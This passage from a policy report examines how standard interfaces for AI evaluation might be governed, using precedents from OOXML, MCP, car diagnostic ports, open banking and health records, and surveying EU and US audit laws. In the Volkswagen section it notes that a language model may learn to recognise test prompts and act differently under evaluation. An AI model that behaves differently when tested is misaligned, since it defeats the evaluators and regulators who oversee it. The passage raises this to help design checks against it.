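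ISO required support from at least two-thirds of the participating national bodies, and objections from no more than a quarter of all the national bodies that voted. In September 2007 the format narrowly missed the second threshold and clearly missed the first:

| | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support among participating members | At least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
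| Objections among all voters | At most 25% | 26% | 14% |

Several countries became participating members shortly before the first ballot. In Sweden, many of Microsoft's business partners joined the national committee just before it voted. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support in connection with the vote. The Swedish institute annulled the result because one participant had voted more than once. The format passed in March 2008 after extensive changes to the text, and ISO rejected appeals from Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela.

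Those changes included a "Strict" version without many of the old features that reviewers disliked and a "Transitional" version that kept them. Office 2010 could read Strict files but saved only Transitional ones. Microsoft had obtained formal approval without changing much about its product.

Microsoft Office remained dominant, and far fewer people used OpenDocument. The published description of Microsoft's format helped competitors open and save Word files, but they had to follow a design that Microsoft had built around its own software. A leading AI developer could similarly offer its own evaluation API to a standards body, and smaller developers would then have to imitate it.

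### Chat Completions

OpenAI introduced its Chat Completions format in March 2023. A program sends a model's name and a list of messages, each labelled by author, and receives the model's next message. So many applications used the format that competitors copied it. DeepSeek, xAI and Google offered compatible interfaces, as did vLLM, software that anyone can use to run an open model. Customers could often change suppliers by editing a web address, an access key and a model name.

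Katz and Shapiro would call these connections adapters, because nobody needed OpenAI's agreement to build one. American law probably made building them less risky, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Google's copying of part of the Java programming interface was fair use.

OpenAI still controls the original format. In March 2025 it released a newer one, the Responses API, and recommended it for new projects while continuing to support Chat Completions. Competitors had no vote in these decisions. Responses can retain a model's reasoning between requests, so a developer that had copied only Chat Completions would have had to build its own way to do this.

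The copies were also incomplete. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation for its compatible connection listed several fields that it ignored, including the one for requesting log-probabilities. OpenAI's first reasoning models didn't return log-probabilities either, although the format had a field for them. An evaluator could therefore use a widely shared format and still not get log-probabilities from either company.

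Competitors probably gained some customers by being compatible with OpenAI's API format, but it's hard to say how many. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language model APIs fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025. Anthropic gained the most over that period, and it mainly sells access through its own format, so compatibility can't explain much of the change.

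### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI assistants to outside tools and data. Someone who wants assistants to use a database writes one MCP server for it, and any assistant that supports the protocol can then connect. OpenAI and Google announced support in spring 2025.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the Agentic AI Foundation, with support from Google, Microsoft and others. By then, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers.

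The transfer had a limited effect on everyday control of MCP. The foundation's board decides on budgets and new projects, but each project sets its own technical direction. At the time, MCP's lead maintainers were the engineers who had created it at Anthropic, and they could veto changes. But Anthropic had given up ownership, and the open-source licence already let anyone copy and modify MCP. Competitors could therefore rely on it without fearing that Anthropic would later close it.

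OpenAI and Google gained access to servers that people had written for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic gained too, because more people had a reason to write servers that Claude could use. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on market shares.

Anthropic's decision to share MCP fits Katz and Shapiro's prediction, since OpenAI had far more users when the protocol came out. An open evaluation interface might also be more likely to come from a developer that isn't the market leader, or from evaluators.

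### Six control points

These cases suggest six places where a company could control an evaluation interface, even one that looks open.

| Control point | Earlier example | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patents | Motorola exchanged GSM licences with four other manufacturers | Whether contributors must license their patents free of charge |
| Votes | Microsoft's partners joined Sweden's committee just before it voted | Who can vote, and when new members gain that right |
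| Reference implementation | Berkeley's free code helped TCP/IP spread | Whether anyone can use and change the code, and who pays for its upkeep |
| Conformance tests | OSI products could conform and still fail to connect | Whether evaluators can run the tests, including tests of optional signals |
| Extensions | OpenAI added retained reasoning through a newer API | Whether outside evaluators get the extra features that a developer uses in its own tests |
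| Right to fork | MCP's licence lets anyone publish a modified version | Whether developers would support a version that evaluators maintained |

The power to block a change may matter more than the power to pass one, because the leading companies will often be satisfied with an interface based on their current systems. Suppose a nine-member committee has three large developers, two small ones, three evaluators and a government agency. If a change needs six votes, four members can block it, so the large developers need only one ally. If it needs a simple majority of five, they need two allies to block it, but the five developers can together outvote everyone else. The committee could require a majority of developers and a majority of evaluators, though that would give each group a veto.

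Conformance tests can catch some problems that votes can't. Suppose an interface reports that a model will begin its answer to a certain prompt with "Yes" 30% of the time. An evaluator can request 1,000 answers and count. About 300 should begin with "Yes", with a typical error of 14 or 15. If only 200 do, either the reported probability is wrong or the evaluator is receiving answers from a different model or with different settings. Even a small university group could afford to run this test, and could do so without seeing the developer's code.

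The right to fork, meaning to copy a project and develop it separately, is less useful for an evaluation interface than for ordinary software. If MCP's maintainers made a bad change, other companies could continue with the old version. Evaluators could write their own version of an evaluation interface, for example one that returned activations, but developers run the servers and could ignore that version.

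### Who might write the interface

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under federal oversight. Developers would voluntarily share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. Once its assessment had proved effective, passing it could become a condition for deploying frontier models in the United States.

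Hassabis's proposal includes some protection against control by the largest companies. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, and models below the frontier would be exempt. But most of the money would probably come from industry, and the body would at first consult the frontier developers when developing its tests. Later it would write tests that the developers couldn't see in advance. The proposal doesn't describe a technical interface, a patent policy or a voting rule.

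The body would also choose and regularly update the benchmarks that decide which models count as "frontier", which none of the earlier standards groups did. Hassabis expects the label to carry "significant prestige". A small developer left out would save the cost of assessment but have no result to show customers, as with the federal review framework.

Other large developers responded warmly. Hassabis had discussed the plan with nearly every major AI company before publishing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). He hoped to see the body operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a federal agency that could block releases immediately, while Sam Altman wants an American-led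 international forum, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The same article warns that a complex certification process would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for companies that already have lawyers and security teams. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that whether such a regulator works would depend on the details of its design.

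Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved towards a body with less public control. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They had first wanted a federal role, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration.

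This differs greatly from the FINRA model. FINRA must submit its rule changes to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. Nothing in the reported plan gives an outside body similar power over the new authority's standards.

The authority would set standards for testing before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. 李佳 (Li Jia), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the planners had not decided on membership rules or whether the authority should run tests itself. They did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry worried that such companies would struggle to take part in writing the standards.

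Katz and Shapiro's model gives some support to this worry. When only some companies in an industry adopt a standard, they may gain at the expense of the others, and they have no reason to consider those losses. The authority could reduce this risk by publishing its drafts, letting non-members comment and vote on technical questions, and allowing anyone to implement the finished standard.

It could also entrench certain evaluators. Li Jia reports that the planners considered Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as a scientific adviser, though they had not yet approached everyone on their list. She would bring unusual expertise, but an evaluator's chief executive shouldn't help decide which competing evaluators qualify.

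A government agency could write the standards instead. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed that NIST develop safety standards and that developers give qualified testers and auditors the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already works with developers to test models before release, as OpenAI notes in *A blueprint for a federal framework*. A public agency has no model to sell, but it would still depend on developers for technical knowledge.

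An international group could also write a standard, though its plans are much less developed. In November, six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, backed a declaration that commits them to common technical standards and some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. If these signatories and the three-company authority each wrote an interface, Anthropic and OpenAI would have a say in both, while Mistral and Cohere might have to implement a second standard that they had no part in writing.

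## What happened when cars, banks and health records had to open a standard interface

Governments have required American carmakers to fit a standard diagnostic port, European banks to let outside apps access customers' accounts, and American suppliers of health record software to build a common interface for patients' data. These are the closest precedents for a compulsory evaluation interface, because each rule gave outsiders a prescribed route into something a company controlled. But none of these cases offers a clean comparison with what would have happened without the rule, so a change in market share after a rule took effect is weak evidence that the rule caused it.

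### A port for emissions faults

The diagnostic port in American cars began as a pollution measure. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (1995) estimates that a fifth of cars and light trucks had serious faults in their emission controls, and that these vehicles produced 60% of all exhaust hydrocarbons. The EPA therefore required new models from 1994 to monitor their own emission controls and warn the driver of faults. By the 1996 model year, new cars had to have the second generation of these systems, known as OBD-II.

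OBD-II standardised the shape of the connector, the requests a diagnostic tool could send and the meaning of common fault codes. Any garage could plug in a generic tool and read, for example, P0420, which means the catalytic converter is underperforming. According to SAE International's *J1979-DA, Digital Annex of E/E Diagnostic Test Modes* (2022), the regulations require cars to support only a minimum set of diagnostic information for generic tools. Carmakers kept their own codes and commands for most other parts of the car, such as the airbags, and their own software for reprogramming the car.

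In 1995 EPA narrowed this gap with a parity rule. Carmakers had to provide independent garages, at a reasonable price, with any emissions-related repair information they gave their dealers, including functions built into dealers' tools. They could withhold a trade secret only if they also withheld it from dealers. The rule also set a limit of one working day for sending out an order.

The port attracted companies that its designers probably hadn't considered. Manufacturers sold cheap code readers to car owners, and insurers such as Progressive used the port for devices that track how customers drive. Carmakers haven't always welcomed this. Mopar, the service brand for Chrysler and Jeep cars, warns in a manual that only an authorised technician should connect equipment to the port, because other devices could impair safety systems.

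Any effect of OBD-II on the repair market is hard to find. EPA cited a 1984 estimate that independent technicians did up to 80% of all repairs, so they dominated the market long before the standard. GAO's *Vehicle Repair*, a 2024 report by the US Congress's audit office, found that companies other than dealers consistently earned about 70% of revenue from cars after their first sale between 2014 and 2023. The two figures aren't comparable, since the first counts repairs and the second measures revenue, including revenue from car washes.

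GAO also found that independent garages' revenue grew by about 43% from 2014 to 2022, and dealers' revenue from repairs and parts by 45%. Most of this period came after a voluntary 2014 agreement in which carmakers promised independent garages nationwide the same repair information as dealers. The rules may still have had a large effect if dealers would otherwise have taken over repairs as cars became more computerised. But independent garages may equally have kept their share because they were cheaper and closer to customers.

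The campaigners Kyle Wiens, Nathan Proctor and Kevin O'Reilly are less satisfied with the result. In a survey for their report *Closing Shop* (2026), 88% of mechanics had turned away a repair in the past year because they lacked the software. About one in five repairs at independent garages needed the manufacturer's software, and buying, downloading, logging in and waiting added an estimated 1.25 hours to each of these, or 15 minutes per repair when averaged over all repairs. Garages with software problems may have been more likely to answer, so the figures could be too high, but they suggest that even when the physical port is free, access to what lies behind it can be expensive.

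### Data that bypasses the port

Most new cars also send fault data to the manufacturer over the mobile network, a technology called telematics. The people who wrote the port's rules did not anticipate this. If a warning light comes on, the carmaker can see the fault and direct the driver to a dealer before an independent garage knows about it.

In 2020, Massachusetts voters approved a law that required cars with telematics to have a standardised, open platform through which owners and their chosen garages could get repair data. The law applied from the 2022 model year, but no such platform existed, and nobody had the job of designing one. Subaru and Kia responded by switching off telematics in new cars registered in the state. The carmakers' trade association sued.

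Carmakers have a real security concern as well as a commercial interest. In 2015, researchers remotely took control of a Jeep through its mobile connection, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The company later added a gateway that blocks some commands sent through the port from unauthorised tools. When a federal judge rejected the industry's lawsuit in February 2025, the trade association argued that the decision would create security risks for customers (WBUR, 2025).

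The carmakers appealed. At a hearing in February 2026, the judges encouraged the two sides to look for a technical solution through mediation, but the state's attorney general declined. *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled in late August. Maine has a similar law, whose deadline for a standard platform is now September 2027. In Congress, a House committee removed wireless data from a national repair bill in May.

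Most of the harm from restricted telematics was still in the future when GAO investigated. Eleven of the 14 independent repair representatives it interviewed agreed that garages didn't yet need wireless data for repairs, and six of eight carmakers didn't give their own dealers access to it. The parity rule has a weakness here, because a carmaker that keeps the data from its dealers doesn't have to share it with independent garages, even if it uses the data to send customers to dealers.

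An AI evaluator could face the same problem. If a contract promised the evaluator the same access as the developer's other outside partners, the developer could comply by giving all of them very little. Promising the same access as the developer's own safety staff, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends for embedded evaluators, would close much of this loophole.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Data from a standard port can also be false. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published tests of diesel cars driven on ordinary roads with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both models had passed the official laboratory test.

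Volkswagen had programmed the cars to detect that test. The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The car used its full emission controls when these matched the laboratory procedure and reduced them on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, which regulators call a defeat device.

The laboratory test didn't use the diagnostic port, and using it would not have revealed the higher emissions, because the cars' onboard diagnostics had failed to detect them. American emissions checks generally rely on these diagnostics to decide whether a car passes, as eCFR's *Emission Control System Performance Warranty Tests* explains. An inspector with a working tool would therefore have had no reason to fail an affected Volkswagen, and a second inspector with a different tool would have reached the same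 wrong conclusion.

The researchers succeeded because they measured the exhaust directly. An AI evaluator could similarly buy ordinary accounts and give the public product the same prompts it used through the evaluation interface. A large difference in the responses would suggest that the developer had supplied the evaluator with a different version or settings.

This check would miss a model that recognises test prompts wherever they come from. Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect a test, but a language model may learn to do so without anyone intending it. To catch such a model, evaluators would need prompts that resemble ordinary use, or access to the internal signals that can reveal when a model recognises a test.

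On-road emissions tests also weren't enough to end the deception. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, which didn't fix the excess emissions. It admitted using a defeat device in September 2015, after American regulators made clear they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models. Independent AI evaluators have no comparable power to keep a product off the market.

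### Banks in Britain and the EU

Britain is the clearest example of a government ordering companies to build one common API. In 2016, its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that only 3% of personal customers changed banks in a year, and concluded that the large, established banks didn't have to compete hard enough. It ordered the nine largest banks in Great Britain and Northern Ireland to give outside apps access to current accounts if the customer agreed. The apps could start payments and read transactions, for example to compare loans.

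The nine banks had to pay for a new organisation that wrote and maintained the specification, led by a trustee whose appointment the CMA approved. This gave the paying banks less control over the specification than a committee of banks would have. Even so, an independent investigation in 2021 criticised the organisation's governance.

The banks also moved slowly. Five of the nine missed the first deadline in January 2018, and by January 2023 only six had completed everything the CMA required.

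The EU's second Payment Services Directive, PSD2, covered far more banks but didn't prescribe one API. Each bank could build a separate interface for outside companies or let them use the one its customers used. Industry groups wrote several competing specifications, including the Berlin Group's NextGenPSD2 and France's STET. A company that wanted to serve customers across Europe still had to handle differences between banks, even among those using the same specification.

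PSD2 had stricter rules on performance than on format. A separate interface had to work as well as the bank's own customer interface, and the bank had to publish statistics on both. If five requests in a row got no reply within 30 seconds, the outside company could presume that the separate interface had failed and use the customer interface instead, unless the bank was exempt from providing this fallback. In 2023 the European Commission proposed making separate interfaces compulsory in most cases, but again decided against a single API.

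The organisation that runs Britain's open banking system counted one million users in January 2020, seven million in January 2023 and 15 million in July 2025, although people who use several services may be counted more than once. Its guidelines recommend that each bank's API be available 99.5% of the time, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. By 2023 average availability was usually above 99%, although a single bank could still have had a much worse week.

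Many companies entered the open banking market. At the end of 2021, Konsentus, which checks the licences of open banking providers, counted more than 200 outside providers in Britain and more than 300 in the European Economic Area. Britain had roughly four times as many per resident. Its common API may have contributed to this difference, but Britain also had an unusually large financial technology industry. The EU may also need fewer licences, because a company licensed in one EU country can operate in the others.

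The market for current accounts changed less. According to a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the four largest banks' share of personal current accounts fell from 68% in 2018 to 64% in 2021, while the share held by new digital banks rose from 1% to 8%. The best-known digital banks, Monzo and Starling, had launched before the deadline, and customers could open accounts with either without using open banking. The figures are therefore poor evidence that the API caused the shift.

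Research across countries gives better evidence about entry. In *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, the economist Tania Babina and colleagues found that investment in financial technology companies rose after governments adopted open banking policies. Because countries acted at different times, the researchers could compare those that had adopted a policy with those that hadn't. But governments may adopt these policies when they expect the industry to grow, so the policies may not have caused the rise. The result also covers open banking policies whether or not they prescribe an API.

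Open banking also created a new kind of intermediary. Companies such as Tink and TrueLayer connect to many banks and sell the combined connection to smaller apps, so each app doesn't have to connect to every bank itself. Visa bought Tink in 2022 for €1.8 billion. An entrant can therefore avoid depending on individual banks but end up depending on an intermediary that a much larger company owns.

### The American dispute over fees

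The United States tried to combine compulsory access with industry standards. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that would have required banks with at least $850 million in assets to share 24 months of transactions with companies their customers had authorised. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) notes that the rule banned fees for this access and let companies use the data only for the product the customer had requested. The CFPB could recognise industry groups whose standards would help banks comply.

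A banking trade group sued within hours. The Trump administration at first agreed that the rule was unlawful and asked the court to cancel it. In July 2025, according to American Banker's *What's next in the fight over the CFPB's open banking rule?*, JPMorgan Chase told data aggregators, the American equivalents of Tink, that it planned to charge them. The plan angered several of the administration's allies, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Tells Judge It Plans to Redo Consumer Data Rights Rule* (2025). The CFPB then asked the court to pause the case so that the agency could revise the rule instead.

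The payments company Stripe called large banks' proposed prices "extortionate" in a letter reported by Payments Dive. Banks replied that aggregators earned money from systems that the banks had paid to build and secure. A price of zero encourages entry but gives a bank little reason to provide more than the minimum. If banks set the price freely, however, they can charge enough to make a competing service unprofitable.

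Suppose a budgeting app earns $12 a year from each customer and checks that customer's account once a day. If the bank charges one cent per request, the app pays $3.65 a year for each customer. At four cents, it pays $14.60, which is more than it earns, so a bank could shut the app out by raising its fee while still answering every request.

A court suspended the rule's deadlines in October 2025 (CFPB, *Personal financial data rights*), so the first one, April 1, 2026, passed without effect. By then JPMorgan had already settled much of the question of access to its customers' data by contract. It said in November 2025 that it had agreements with the aggregators that make more than 95% of requests for that data.

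The CFPB sent a new open banking proposal to the White House for review in August 2026 without publishing it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* cites a law firm's report that banks might have to answer a certain number of data requests for free and could charge for the rest. Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reports that experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fees.

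The American market grew without an order. Companies had long used customers' passwords to log in and copy data from their accounts, a practice called screen scraping. Large banks later replaced much of this with APIs under private contracts. The Financial Data Exchange, an industry standards group, counted more than 100 million customer connections to its API in 2025. Connections aren't directly comparable with Britain's 15 million users, but the American growth suggests that some of Britain's might also have happened without an order.

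### Health records and Epic

Epic Systems is the biggest American supplier of the software hospitals use to keep patients' records. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, suppliers that wanted federal certification had to offer an API that outside software could use "without special effort". Hospitals need certified software to avoid losing some federal money. A 2020 regulation specified the API, and regulators later extended the deadline for providing it to the end of 2022.

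The API uses a standard called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which divides a record into small units, such as a prescription or a laboratory result. An app can request all the prescriptions of a patient who has authorised it, and receive them in the same format from Epic as from another supplier. The rule covers a common set of data and mainly lets apps read it. Suppliers keep their own databases, billing tools and screens for doctors, and they don't have to let every app write to a record.

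The Act also banned information blocking, which means practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The ban can cover a slow reply, an excessive fee or an unreasonable contract, even if the API works properly. A software supplier breaks the rule if it knows, or should know, that a practice is likely to interfere. The regulation originally had eight exceptions, including ones for privacy, security and preventing harm.

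Patients' electronic access to their own records must be free. Suppliers can recover some costs from hospitals but can charge app developers only limited fees, so FHIR avoided much of the dispute over price that stalled open banking in the United States. Fines of up to $1 million per violation became possible only in September 2023, nearly seven years after the Act, and the government apparently hadn't announced any by September 2025, when it promised stricter enforcement.

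Epic opposed the rule before it was final, arguing that apps could misuse patients' data. In January 2020, its chief executive, Judy Faulkner, urged hospitals to object, and about 60 health systems signed a letter. Apple and Microsoft supported the rule, and both could benefit from easier access to health records. Once the rule was in force, Epic implemented FHIR and published its documentation. In 2024, the data company Particle Health sued Epic, alleging that it had blocked competition. Epic said it had acted to protect patients' privacy.

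Epic's market share rose throughout. KLAS Research put it at about 31% of acute care hospitals in 2020 and 36% in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic sees biggest year for hospital EHR growth* gives 42.3% for 2024, and TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment* gives 43.7% for 2025, compared with 21.9% for Oracle Health, the second-largest supplier.

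Epic's share grew by roughly 2.5 percentage points a year before the deadline and about as fast afterwards, so its growth doesn't show that FHIR helped it. HIT Consultant describes Epic's success with large health systems as a trend that had already lasted a decade. Oracle's customers were also waiting to see its new product. Smaller suppliers may have found certification harder to afford, but Epic's share alone can't confirm this.

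FHIR was also unlikely to reduce Epic's market share. It lets apps read records in Epic's software, which makes that software more useful to hospitals. Moving a whole health system to another supplier still takes years and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The regulation separately requires suppliers to let hospitals export all their records, but exporting data is only a small part of switching.

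Entry by app developers is a better measure, though the evidence is thin. In federal surveys, 38% of people with online access to their records used an app in 2020, and 57% did in 2024. Many of these app users may have used MyChart, Epic's own app, and few people reported using an app to combine records from several providers. Apple's Health Records, one of the best-known outside services, launched in 2018, before the regulation existed.

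### What the rules required

The rules differ most in what they did beyond the port or API itself.

| | Cars, US | Banks, Britain | Banks, EU | Health records, US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Minimum emissions data, plus the emissions repair information that dealers get | Current accounts at nine banks, through one common API | Payment accounts at nearly all banks, without one common API | A common set of data through FHIR, mainly for reading |
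| Price | "Reasonable" for repair information | Free | Free | Free for patients, with limits on other fees |
| Performance | Orders sent within one working day | 99.5% availability recommended | As good as the bank's own customer interface | Certification tests, but no fixed availability target |
| Enforcement | Regulators can refuse to approve a new model | Public instructions from the CMA | National regulators | Loss of certification, or fines of up to $1 million per violation |
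| Updating | Revisions by EPA, California and SAE | One central organisation | Several industry groups | Government approves specific versions |

Prices caused the most trouble where the rule left them open to challenge. Carmakers had considerable freedom because their prices only had to be "reasonable", and campaigners now want a legal cap on software prices. American banks opposed a ban on fees, while British banks had to accept one as part of a remedy for weak competition. An evaluation interface would need a rule on who pays for computing as well as for access, because a deep test can cost far more to run than sending a customer's transactions.

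The performance rules are the easiest to copy. For example, if a contract gives evaluators extra time when their connection fails, it could define a failure using PSD2's test of five unanswered requests.

Someone also has to maintain the specification. Britain set up an organisation to do this and gave it funding and a deadline. Massachusetts required a platform that nobody had designed, and the state was still in court six years later. The lawsuit and the security dispute probably explain much of that delay, but a finished design would at least have given the judges something concrete to assess.

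Even well-maintained standards change slowly compared with AI. EPA's *Vehicle Emissions On-Board Diagnostics (OBD)* lists major rules on repair information in 1995, 2003 and 2009. The 2020 health regulation relies on FHIR's fourth release, and suppliers could still use that release for certification after the fifth came out in 2023. A fault code from 1996 still means much the same today, and prescriptions don't change much either, but an AI evaluation interface that stayed fixed for six years would miss several generations of models and probably some of the signals evaluators most needed.

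### Evaluators are a different kind of user

Carmakers, banks and hospitals could spread the cost of an interface over millions of potential users. Suppose an AI developer spends $3 million a year on one, as in the earlier example. That is $3 each for a million users, but $250,000 each for twelve evaluators. The expense could still be worthwhile, because everyone would benefit if an evaluation prevented a serious accident. But few evaluators could pay that much, so the developers or the public would probably have to.

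A rigid format is less necessary for AI evaluation than it was for banks because there are fewer users. Developers can verify twelve organisations individually and negotiate special access for an unusual test. A bank's API has to handle hundreds of companies and millions of customers, so a custom agreement with every app would have been impractical.

Another difference is that an AI developer's customers can't authorise an evaluator to read a model's activations, because these reveal information about the developer's product. Evaluators therefore depend on the developer's consent or on a legal duty to provide access. A bank customer, by contrast, has a right to their own transactions and can authorise an app to read them. Patients have similar rights over their records, and car owners have at least a plausible claim to their car's fault data.

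A stolen bank authorisation exposes one customer's account until the bank cancels it, whereas unlimited access to a model's internal signals could help someone copy the whole model, which the developer couldn't undo. The security exceptions in an evaluation interface would therefore have to be broader than those for banks, but a developer could use broad exceptions to refuse an inconvenient test. The health rule on information blocking partly solves this problem by requiring a supplier that relies on the security exception to show that its practice addresses a specific risk and doesn't discriminate between users.

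These interfaces mainly let outsiders offer repairs, budgeting tools and health apps alongside the products of companies that often stayed dominant. None was meant to help a new company build cars or write hospital software. The cases are therefore most relevant to whether an evaluation interface would help new evaluators enter the market. They give little direct evidence about whether it would protect leading AI developers from competition.

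The banking rules offer a way to limit the burden on small developers. Britain's order applied to nine large banks, and smaller banks could adopt the common API voluntarily once the nine had paid for its design. The American data rule exempted banks with less than $850 million in assets and gave the smallest covered banks four more years to comply than the largest. A law on AI evaluation could make the largest developers build the first version of the interface and publish the code, although small developers would still have to pay for running it and for the reviews that come with each test.

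## Would audit laws and accreditation narrow the market?

Size thresholds like those in banking already appear in AI law. Illinois will require outside audits only of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These thresholds protect small developers, but the new rules also determine who may work as an evaluator, and they protect small evaluators much less.

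### Who must give access, and to whom

The EU has given its regulator the broadest right of access. The European Commission's *Article 92* (2026) lets the AI Office, part of the Commission, test a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether it complies with the AI Act if the developer's documents don't settle that. The detailed rules entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

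The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a developer's API, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs, or request any access that the developer's employees have. The regulation doesn't prescribe a common interface. Each decision must specify the technical means and the deadline for one developer, and can set a minimum speed. A developer that limited the Commission to 100 answers an hour, as in the earlier example, could then be violating a specific order.

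If the Commission reused the same technical requirements in every decision, developers would probably build systems to match them. The requirements could then become a de facto interface that no standards body had approved.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run these tests. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer under test or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. Nearly every evaluator with experience of frontier models has such a contract. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and an unpaid agreement is still a contract. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude such evaluators, so their eligibility depends largely on how strictly officials apply it.

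Small evaluators may benefit from the security rule, because the Commission considers whether an expert has security protocols or access to them. A university group could presumably use another organisation's secure facility. But the Commission may keep a standing list of experts and choose from it without a new competition, which would favour evaluators that were established when it drew up the list.

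The Code of Practice covers evaluations that developers arrange themselves. Charnock and colleagues quote Appendix 3.5, under which signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. The appendix exempts models that are as safe as one already assessed, and developers that searched early but couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Strict qualifications could therefore reduce outside testing, because if few evaluators met them, more developers could truthfully report that they had found nobody.

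Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois all have frontier AI laws, but only Illinois requires independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require them every year from January 1, 2028. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding audits by moving its models to a small subsidiary.

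An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer follows its published safety framework and whether its internal controls are adequate. The auditor doesn't necessarily have to test a model, so many of these audits may not need an API. It is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to work on site and restrict note-taking and copying. The Act requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format but doesn't specify the format.

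California enacted two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks, technologies and methods. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard would be relevant evidence but wouldn't decide the case. Insurers and large customers might therefore start asking for audits even though the law doesn't require them.

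The second law is stricter with auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules. The exemption avoids regulating them twice, but makes entry easier for an accounting firm than for a new technical evaluator. In SB 813, a "covered AI audit" checks the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 defines the term the same way, a research group that only tests models' capabilities probably won't have to register.

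CNBC reports that the White House accord of September 2026 is a single page, which Trump called "morally binding". The reported parts of it do not define independence or describe an interface.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would also use independent verification organisations. Fathom, which proposed the idea in 2025, helped draft the bill. OpenAI supports that part of the bill, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the two California laws. Their support is weak evidence that the rules favour them, since the California laws don't require either company to be audited.

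| Rule | Who must give access | Who may evaluate or audit | Interface |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 92 and its implementing regulation | Any general-purpose AI developer that the Commission orders to do so | AI Office staff and appointed experts | The Commission specifies the technical means in each case |
| EU, Code of Practice | Signatories whose models have systemic risk, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | None |
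| Illinois, from 2028 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Competent auditors with no financial interest in the developer | None |
| California, SB 813 | Nobody | Designation is optional | None |
| California, AB 1405, from 2029 | Nobody | Only registered auditors may do covered audits | None in the official digest |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | An independent auditor or evaluator | None reported |

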